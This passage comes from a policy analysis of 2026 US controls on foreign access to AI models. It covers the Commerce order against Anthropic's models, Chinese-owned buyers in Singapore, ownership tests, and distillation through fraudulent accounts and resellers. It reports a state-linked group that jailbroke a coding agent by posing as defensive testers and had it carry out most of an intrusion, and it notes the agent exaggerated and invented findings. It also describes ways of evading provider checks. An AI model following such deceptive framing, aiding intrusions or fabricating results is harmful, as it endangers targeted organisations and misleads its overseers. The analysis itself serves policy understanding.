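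Together, the two grounds seem strong enough to justify restrictions on weights, and perhaps a control aimed at military intelligence in the named countries, but they look like a weak basis for cutting off every foreign user of a hosted model.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Only a court could have settled these questions, and for a few days a ruling seemed possible. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington, DC. Its platform relied on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction. The company described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable,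 and existential".

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency sanctions powers to protect the free flow of information. This argument would matter most if the government tried to restrict access through sanctions, which might otherwise be easier to use than the EAR because they already cover some cloud services for Russia.

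Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic was not a party and did not bring its own challenge. So no court ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and the department can still claim that it is.

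### The evidence on cyberattacks

The order stemmed from a fear that a foreign state would use the models to break into computer systems. This had already happened with a weaker model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state with high confidence.

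Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the attackers built software around the agent and convinced it that it was doing defensive testing. The attackers then left it an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including looking for weaknesses, exploiting them, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and made some up, so people had to check its work.

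The case supports the government's view that model access can be dangerous by itself, since the attackers needed neither the weights nor advanced chips. It provides less support for a nationality test, because people who lied to the model about what they were doing would presumably have lied about their citizenship too.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. The centre also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Anthropic then reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

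It is unclear whether this particular jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check it.

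Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because a very strong safeguard can still have a serious weakness, but the department has not published an evaluation that would show one.

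There is still a reasonable case for acting first and explaining later. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and nobody can undo the attacks it makes possible. The is-informed letter was the fastest legal tool available. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions, neither of which the letter provided.

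If the problem was a jailbreak, however, excluding only foreigners would not have solved it, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts. The department wanted to take a product off the market, and it used export law, which applies to foreigners, apparently because no law let it order a recall. The order took the product off the market only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

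### What denial achieves when open models are close behind

Barring foreigners from closed models denies them only the capabilities that open-weight models lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI measured that difference in July 2026 by testing Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights the company planned to publish by July 27. The results below are as Woodward and Rogoyski report them.

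| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The 41 flaws come from the ExploitBench benchmark and were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open model. The simulated network was weakly defended, and a human expert would need about twenty hours to carry out the attack on it.

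The testers turned off safeguards on the closed models to measure their maximum capability. The comparison is therefore a good guide to what an attacker would gain from a jailbroken Fable 5, or from Mythos 5. It overstates what an ordinary foreign user lost in June, because Fable 5 would have refused much of this work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber score is based on one benchmark, and ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

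Denying access would probably have quite different effects on the two kinds of task. On the simulated network, an attacker can compensate for a weaker model by making more attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 65 percent of the time needs three. At the £65 per attempt that the British centre reported for its own exercise, 22 attempts would cost about £1,400, a negligible sum for an intelligence service. But more attempts also give a defender more chances to detect the attack.

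Repeated attempts may not help with the hardest exploits. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models succeeded with about half. For these exploits, denying access to the closed models withholds a real ability, at least until an open model catches up. Woodward and Rogoyski see the gap narrowing. These figures describe the models of July 2026, and both open and closed models are changing quickly.

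There is a case for restricting a model like Mythos 5, because it has fewer safeguards and can do things that no open model can. The case for restricting Fable 5 depends on whether its safeguards hold. The order covered only one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models stayed available to the same foreigners, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

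The value of a delay also depends on who can use it. If closed models are some months ahead, defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The June order took the models away from defenders too. The June 26 exemption restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations that run or protect critical infrastructure, but their counterparts in allied countries had to wait.

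### The effect on allies

Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, The Next Web reports. The institute had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order interrupted a friendly government's search for the sort of weakness the US government was worried about.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that allies now know the United States can withdraw it within days. They add that the risk is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

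Allies cannot easily build their own replacements. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China control about 90 percent of frontier computing power, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources regionally, and keep open-weight models running on their own computers as a backup.

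If customers follow that last recommendation, controls like the June order could help China. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and the US government cannot switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. A hospital or ministry that worries about suddenly losing access therefore has a reason to choose a Chinese model, even if an American one is better. A predictable rule aimed at named countries would make that reason much weaker.

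Some evidence supports this concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, published on July 31, found that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to a summary in MeriTalk. These efforts do not necessarily mean lost customers. The outage lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Any lasting damage will come from buyers who expect another shutdown.

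The government's dispute with Anthropic made the order harder for allies to interpret. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were in court when the order was issued, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Rozenshtein reports that some saw the order as part of a campaign to punish the company. Nothing in the public record proves this, but a foreign customer deciding how much to rely on American models would have to consider the possibility.

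### Government review of new models after the order

The government has relied on early access and lists of approved users instead of a general rule. An executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, set up a voluntary framework in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early use. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

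On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. HSF Kramer reports a similar request about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Axios, OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

Kessler linked this voluntary framework to the power Lutnick had used in June. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler also said the government would probably develop more rules on releases. But if the Miami Herald's source is right, Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5 and received its approval, so a developer could reasonably doubt that cooperation offers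 much protection.

Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would take into account how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the government adopted a similar scale, developers would have a better idea of what might trigger another order.

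Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds under a temporary classification that the EAR reserve for newly controlled items. All developers would then face the same test.

After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to work with the government on which Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5. A foreign organization's access to the most capable models may therefore depend on an informal understanding between the developer and the U.S. government, with no license to apply for or published criteria to meet.

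## Chinese-owned companies buying American models in Singapore

In July 2026, less than two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling access to their advanced models to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon accuses all three parent companies, which are among China's largest technology companies, of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI and Google confirmed the sales, which were legal (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026).

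The dispute over Chinese-owned companies buying American models in Singapore is about whether those companies should count as Chinese. For eighteen days in June, a Canadian programmer could not use Fable 5, while a Singapore unit of Tencent could lawfully be a customer of OpenAI. The sales in Singapore were made openly to subsidiaries of well-known groups, so catching forged paperwork would not have stopped them.

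### What the 1260H list does

The Pentagon made its accusation in a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires it to publish. The Pentagon can list a company that makes no weapons if it contributes to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces.

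The list mainly affects what the Pentagon buys. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying their products through other suppliers follows a year later. Neither ban stops an American company from selling to a listed one. Being listed still hurts a company's reputation, and Alibaba has asked a US court to take it off the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

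BIS's Entity List is the blacklist that does restrict sales. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the sales were legal because export controls target particular entities and places, and Singapore is not one of those places.

Even if BIS added the three Singapore units to the Entity List, that might not be enough to block their accounts. Sellers would need licenses to export controlled items to them, but the government would still have to show that model access is an export, which the June order assumed and no court has decided.

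### What each company allows

No law applies, so each seller has set its own policy. OpenAI has blocked access from China since July 2024, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). But it told the Financial Times that it lets "certain companies" with Chinese owners use its tools in countries where it can apply security measures and watch for misuse. Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, but conceded that geographic limits alone cannot prevent it because sophisticated users get around them.

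In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would refuse service to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China, regardless of where the customer operates. It argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily resist that pressure. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the policy would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

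The fourth seller is Microsoft, which has its own right to sell OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and does not apply OpenAI's limits on Chinese customers.

| Seller | Customer in mainland China | Chinese-owned customer in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct access | Some companies, where OpenAI can monitor use |
| Google | Not offered | Yes, but the terms forbid distillation |
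| Anthropic | No | No, if the Chinese stake is over 50 percent |
| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models | Yes | Yes |

Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Biden administration official, thinks the government should settle the matter. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he thinks companies based in China should not have the most advanced models, wherever they use them. That is in effect a headquarters test for model access, like the one BIS already applies to advanced chips.

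OpenAI's policy has one advantage over a ban because a seller can monitor customers it can identify. OpenAI said that in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and that it had reported them to the US government. Anthropic, which bans Alibaba, says Alibaba used its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba has not commented on the allegation. If OpenAI and Anthropic are right, Anthropic's ban did not keep Alibaba out and may have made its use harder to detect.

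However, OpenAI suspended the users only after seeing signs of copying, and a suspension does not recover the answers they had already saved. OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Outsiders can't easily judge a policy that depends on monitoring if the seller doesn't say how often it detects suspicious activity.

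### Microsoft, ByteDance and the response in Washington

A Chinese company may not need a Singapore subsidiary to buy American models. iFeng's *微软在中国拓展AI业务* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, describes Microsoft as the main provider of OpenAI's models in China and names Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent among its customers there. The largest is ByteDance, which was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to Constantin's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (2026).

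In November 2026, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms were distilling its models, although nobody has reported that ByteDance was one of them (*ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*, 2026). A developer's rules about who can buy its models evidently have little effect if a partner can sell the same models under different rules.

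Congress responded more quickly and specifically to the ByteDance talks than it had to the Singapore sales. On the day the news broke, the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing, a request that does not oblige Microsoft to drop the deal. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the company "should not sell AI tools to ByteDance" and pointed to Microsoft's Pentagon contracts (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

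Other responses were more general. In August, a group of senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days what standards it uses to limit access to advanced models. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) called for a public and lasting framework and argued that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build and use American models. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. That would punish anyone who copied the models' capabilities, whereas McGuire's approach would bar the customer before any copying took place.

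BIS has not issued a rule on the Singapore sales. Its November 2026 rule covers chips bound for overseas data centers, and a subsidiary that opens an account with OpenAI does not need any chips.

### How to decide whether a company is Chinese

A ban on Chinese companies has to define which companies are Chinese, and existing rules and policies do this in several ways. The simplest is by place of registration. Under this test, a firm incorporated in Singapore is Singaporean, and a seller can confirm that from the company register in a few minutes. But a Chinese group can pass the test just by registering a subsidiary in Singapore.

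A headquarters test works well for the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are clearly based in China, but less well when no single owner has a majority or when founders move the whole company to Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes how the Chinese government disregarded the Singapore registration of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. China may therefore claim authority over a company that an American seller's headquarters test would treat as Singaporean.

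A 50 percent test adds up shares, and the result depends on how one does the sum. Suppose that a holding company owns 60 percent of a Singapore firm, and that a Chinese group owns 55 percent of the holding company. Multiplying the two stakes gives the group's share of the firm's profits:

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

On that method the firm is 33 percent Chinese and passes.

The US Treasury, which has long used a 50 percent test for sanctions, instead applies the test separately to each link in the ownership chain. The Chinese group owns at least half of the holding company, so the holding company counts as Chinese. The holding company owns at least half of the Singapore firm, so the firm counts as Chinese too. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership, says the math "resets" at each level.

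Testing ownership link by link makes more sense if the concern is control. With 55 percent of the holding company, the Chinese group can normally decide how the holding company votes its 60 percent of the firm, and therefore who runs the firm. The group's share of the profits has little to do with that. If a group owns exactly half of a company, which owns half of a second company, and so on, the group has only a 6.25 percent interest in the fourth company, but the link-by-link test still covers that company.

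But the link-by-link method can also miss a large stake, as the last row of this table shows. In the table, the parent is assumed to be whoever owns most of the shares.

| Owners of the Singapore firm | Registration test | Headquarters test | 50 percent test, link by link | Chinese share by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese group owns all of it | Passes | Fails | Fails | 100% |
| A holding company owns 60%; a Chinese group owns 55% of the holding company | Passes | Fails | Fails | 33% |
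| A Chinese group owns 49%; many small investors own the rest | Passes | Unclear | Passes | 49% |
| A Chinese group owns 49% directly, plus 49% of a holding company that owns the other 51% | Passes | Unclear | Passes | 74% |

In the last case, the holding company is only 49 percent Chinese-owned, so neither its stake nor the group's indirect interest through it counts. Only the group's direct 49 percent stake counts, and that is under the threshold. The firm therefore passes, even though the Chinese group would collect almost three quarters of its profits.

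Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" but doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership. It also refers more broadly to ownership structures that put a company under control from an unsupported region, which suggests the link-by-link reading. But its threshold is "more than" 50 percent, while the Treasury's is 50 percent or more. A joint venture split evenly between a Chinese and a Singaporean company would fail the Treasury's test but not Anthropic's numerical one.

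### The Affiliates Rule

BIS adopted the link-by-link test for its own blacklists on September 29, 2025. Until then, its restrictions on a listed company applied to the company's branches but not to its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. BIS wrote in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed companies could set up new foreign companies to evade the controls, and that it kept having to issue new rules to catch up.

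The new Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed companies, counting their stakes together. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent, so C falls under the rule. If C owns half of Company D, then D does too, although A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of D. Each company covered this way is subject to the strictest license terms that apply to any of its owners.

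Under the rule, sellers had to find out who owned their customers. BIS could hold a seller liable for an unlicensed export even if the seller did not know about the listed owner. A seller that knew a listed company held a stake but did not know its size had to determine it, get a license or find an exception. Stakes below 50 percent did not trigger the restrictions, but BIS said sellers should look more closely when a listed company held a significant minority stake in a customer or shared board members with it.

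That would probably catch the 74 percent case in the table if the seller noticed it, but noticing it takes work. BIS acknowledged that the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company, and that ownership can be hard to trace when a company on the list is privately held.

The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Under the suspension notice, the rule was to return automatically a year later (Federal Register, 2025).

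It did not return, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, days before the deadline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China, according to Kharon. China also extended its own suspensions by two months, including the one on export controls against 16 American entities, Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for the state-run Global Times.

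BIS justified the rule by saying that the old standard did not sufficiently protect national security. The government then returned to that standard for at least fourteen months in exchange for trade concessions. The danger may still be real, since governments trade one interest against another. But it is now harder for Washington to convince Singapore, or an American seller, that foreign subsidiaries are too risky to deal with.

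Even if the rule had been in force, it would probably not have applied to the Singapore sales. It covers affiliates of companies on the Entity List, a separate BIS list of military end users and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. The Pentagon's 1260H list is not among them. The rule restricts exports of items, so the same doubt about whether model access is an export also applies here.

### Is a subsidiary with local customers a conduit?

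The best defense of the sales is that the subsidiaries are real businesses. Singapore is a regional base for many American and Chinese technology companies. Ang notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both opened labs there, and that Tencent has invested more. If a Chinese-owned shopping service uses an American model to answer complaints from Singaporean customers, China's military seems to gain little. Refusing the sale would cost the American company revenue, and the shopping service could switch to a Chinese open-weight model that handles complaints well enough.

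This defense is sound for that use of the model, but the customer can use the same account for other things. Programmers in the same office could use the account to write code for products that the group sells in China. Engineers at the parent's headquarters could send their requests through the subsidiary's network, which would make them look to the seller like requests from Singapore. Someone could also save the model's answers to shoppers' questions and pass them to the team that trains the parent's own model.

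BIS already has a standard for physical goods that could apply to model access. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, sellers may deal with a listed company's subsidiary, but the law firm Blank Rome advises them to check for signs that it will pass the goods to its parent. According to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon, a sale probably breaks the law if the subsidiary "acts as an agent, a front, or a shell company" for the listed parent. Because the test concerns conduct, a subsidiary with its own customers and reasons to buy could pass it. The test is difficult to apply to model access because evidence of that conduct is hard to get.

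OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-affiliated users is the most relevant evidence so far, and it counts against the defense, but it is weak. OpenAI suspected distillation but has not published proof, and the suspended users could work anywhere in the Alibaba group. The suspension therefore does not show that the Singapore unit passed anything to its parent. There is no comparable public evidence about Baidu's or Tencent's units.

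Holidays can help show whether the people using a Singapore company's account are in China. If use drops during China's break in the first week of October but not on August 9, Singapore's national day, the users are probably in China. Some more obvious checks would not help much. Network addresses show where traffic leaves a company's network, which may not be where the user is. The time of day does not help because Singapore and China share a time zone, and requests in Chinese prove little because many people in Singapore speak Mandarin.

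The pattern of use is likely to reveal more. Requests from a customer-service tool rise and fall with the number of shoppers, and most concern orders and refunds. Someone collecting training data tends to send large batches on many subjects and ask the model to show its reasoning or grade another model's answers. Volume alone is a poor guide because a popular shopping app also sends millions of requests, but a seller can compare an account's volume with the size of the business. Millions of requests from a small sales office would be suspicious.

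The subsidiary would have to supply the rest:

- **Product records** that link each request to a local product and, in anonymized form, to a local customer.
- **Access lists** that show which employees can use the account, who employs them and where they work.
- **Storage records** that show where the company keeps the model's answers and whether staff at the parent can open them.
- **Group accounts** that show whether the parent reimburses the subsidiary for its spending on the model.

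A seller could require these records in the contract and have an outside auditor check them each year. A company with a genuine local business should be able to produce most of them. But an auditor can examine only the records the subsidiary hands over, and those would not show an engineer copying answers to a private drive.

Asking who owns the company takes little effort compared with all this, which helps explain why Anthropic chose an ownership test, but the test also turns away the shopping service. As a middle course, a provider could sell Chinese-owned subsidiaries access for a named product only, limit the volume based on the product's customer base, and withhold its most capable models. If the limit closely matched the product's needs, the parent company could use little of the access without leaving the local service short.

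## Resellers and false accounts

The Singapore units of Alibaba and Tencent buy American models under their own names. Other Chinese customers hide their names, so the seller may see only what looks like a programmer in Singapore. These customers may have no link to the third country except the address on the account.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access to its Claude models this way so they could train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through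 long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Later reports gave larger numbers. In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

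| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek, at its July rate, would have needed about four hours to match all the activity Anthropic attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together, but at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges reported in September were missing from the June letter. Either the campaign grew sharply after June 5 or Anthropic had overlooked most of it.

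Some of this traffic was for answering customers rather than for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, used what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyze surveillance video of a single person. If Anthropic is right, someone the controls are meant to exclude was unknowingly using Claude and sending Chinese security data to an American company.

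### Attribution and replies

To attribute the February cases, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fit its published product plans.

That is much better evidence than an address in China. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls.

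Other American companies have made similar complaints. In February, OpenAI warned members of the House China committee that DeepSeek still seemed to be distilling leading American models and had found new ways to hide it, according to Defense One (2026). Just Security reports that Google described attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). All but StepFun were on Anthropic's lists. The agencies do not say how much of their evidence came from the American developers, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

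The advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later than that, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have published detailed replies. Chinese officials have defended distillation in general. A US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, said the Chinese side called it a standard technique when US officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. According to the official, the Chinese side also said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. A commentary from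 Fudan University describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Answers that spell out the reasoning are especially useful for distillation because a model trained on them can learn the intermediate steps. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades to train the weaker model.

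Even a small collection of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers in a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's models further. A volume limit that stopped Alibaba's alleged campaign might not stop a project of that size.

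Distillation weakens export controls because it lets a company with few chips benefit from computing that an American developer has already paid for. The copy also loses the original's protections, because Anthropic's safeguards work partly through separate systems that screen requests, and training on Claude's answers does not copy those systems. Anthropic says it found large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also says a distilled model could become better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if few of the exchanges concerned those subjects. Anthropic published no measurements with these claims, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

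Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

The main dispute is over how much of China's progress distillation explains. The three US agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company. The later advisory lists models and skills but gives no estimate of what share of the training data came from American models or how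 much worse the Chinese models would have been without that data.

The accusation about Kimi K3 shows how hard such claims are to judge. In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable 5 to build K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*), and the September advisory repeats the claim. But Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and again from July 1, and British and American testers were already evaluating K3 in July, so any copying must have been fast and probably came late in K3's training. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to take data from Fable, and it was by Zhipu, not Moonshot. Zhipu wanted the model's cyber skills and gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

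Zhipu also provides the best evidence that a developer's defenses can slow a rival. It planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That month it instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three times its size. So the safeguards may have delayed one product without slowing the company much overall.

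### The resale market

The Chinese laboratories could use existing resellers instead of creating thousands of accounts themselves. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), drawing on research by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a gray market that sells access to American models in mainland China to professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, among others. The resellers obtain accounts under false or borrowed identities, take payment in local currency and pass customers' requests to the models. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed in with those of unrelated customers.

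Customers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use up free trial credits and split subscriptions among several people. Anthropic says some also pay with stolen cards. Others cheat customers by substituting a cheaper model. Resellers can also save customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data, and the buyers may include Chinese laboratories.

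A laboratory can distill a model without holding an account. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had collected them from users of other services. It also says MiniMax set up its own resale business through a shell company, which sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this omission that the purpose was to collect conversations. That is plausible, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

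Resellers also serve customers who worry governments for other reasons. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, access to American models, but the operator returned within days.

### What a provider can check

A model provider can look at how a customer pays, ask for identity documents, see where the connection appears to come from and study how the account is used.

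Payment details are the easiest thing for a provider to check, since it has to collect the money anyway. But they reveal little about who is using the account, and strict card rules exclude people in poorer countries who lack an internationally accepted card.

Identity documents give the provider more information, but a reseller can forge them or find a real person willing to pass the check. Honest users have to trust an AI company with a copy of their passport, and some will refuse or have no document the company accepts.

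Network location is easy to check but can be misread. A Chinese student in Tokyo correctly appears to be in Japan, but a Japanese engineer on a business trip to Shanghai appears to be a customer from China. People also hide their location for privacy or to get around censorship.

Patterns of use are the most informative evidence of distillation. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts, spread over many accounts, about one valuable skill. The three US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. But a university testing a model on thousands of exam questions also sends repetitive prompts in bulk, and a tutoring company might ask for the same worked solutions as a rival laboratory. *DistillGuard* (2026), a paper on defenses against distillation, points out that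 the provider cannot inspect what a customer later does with the answers.

Even an accurate check will stop many honest customers if false accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 25,000 are false. A check that catches 95 percent of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones would produce:

false accounts flagged: 0.95 × 25,000 = 23,750

real accounts flagged: 0.01 × 99,975,000 = 999,750

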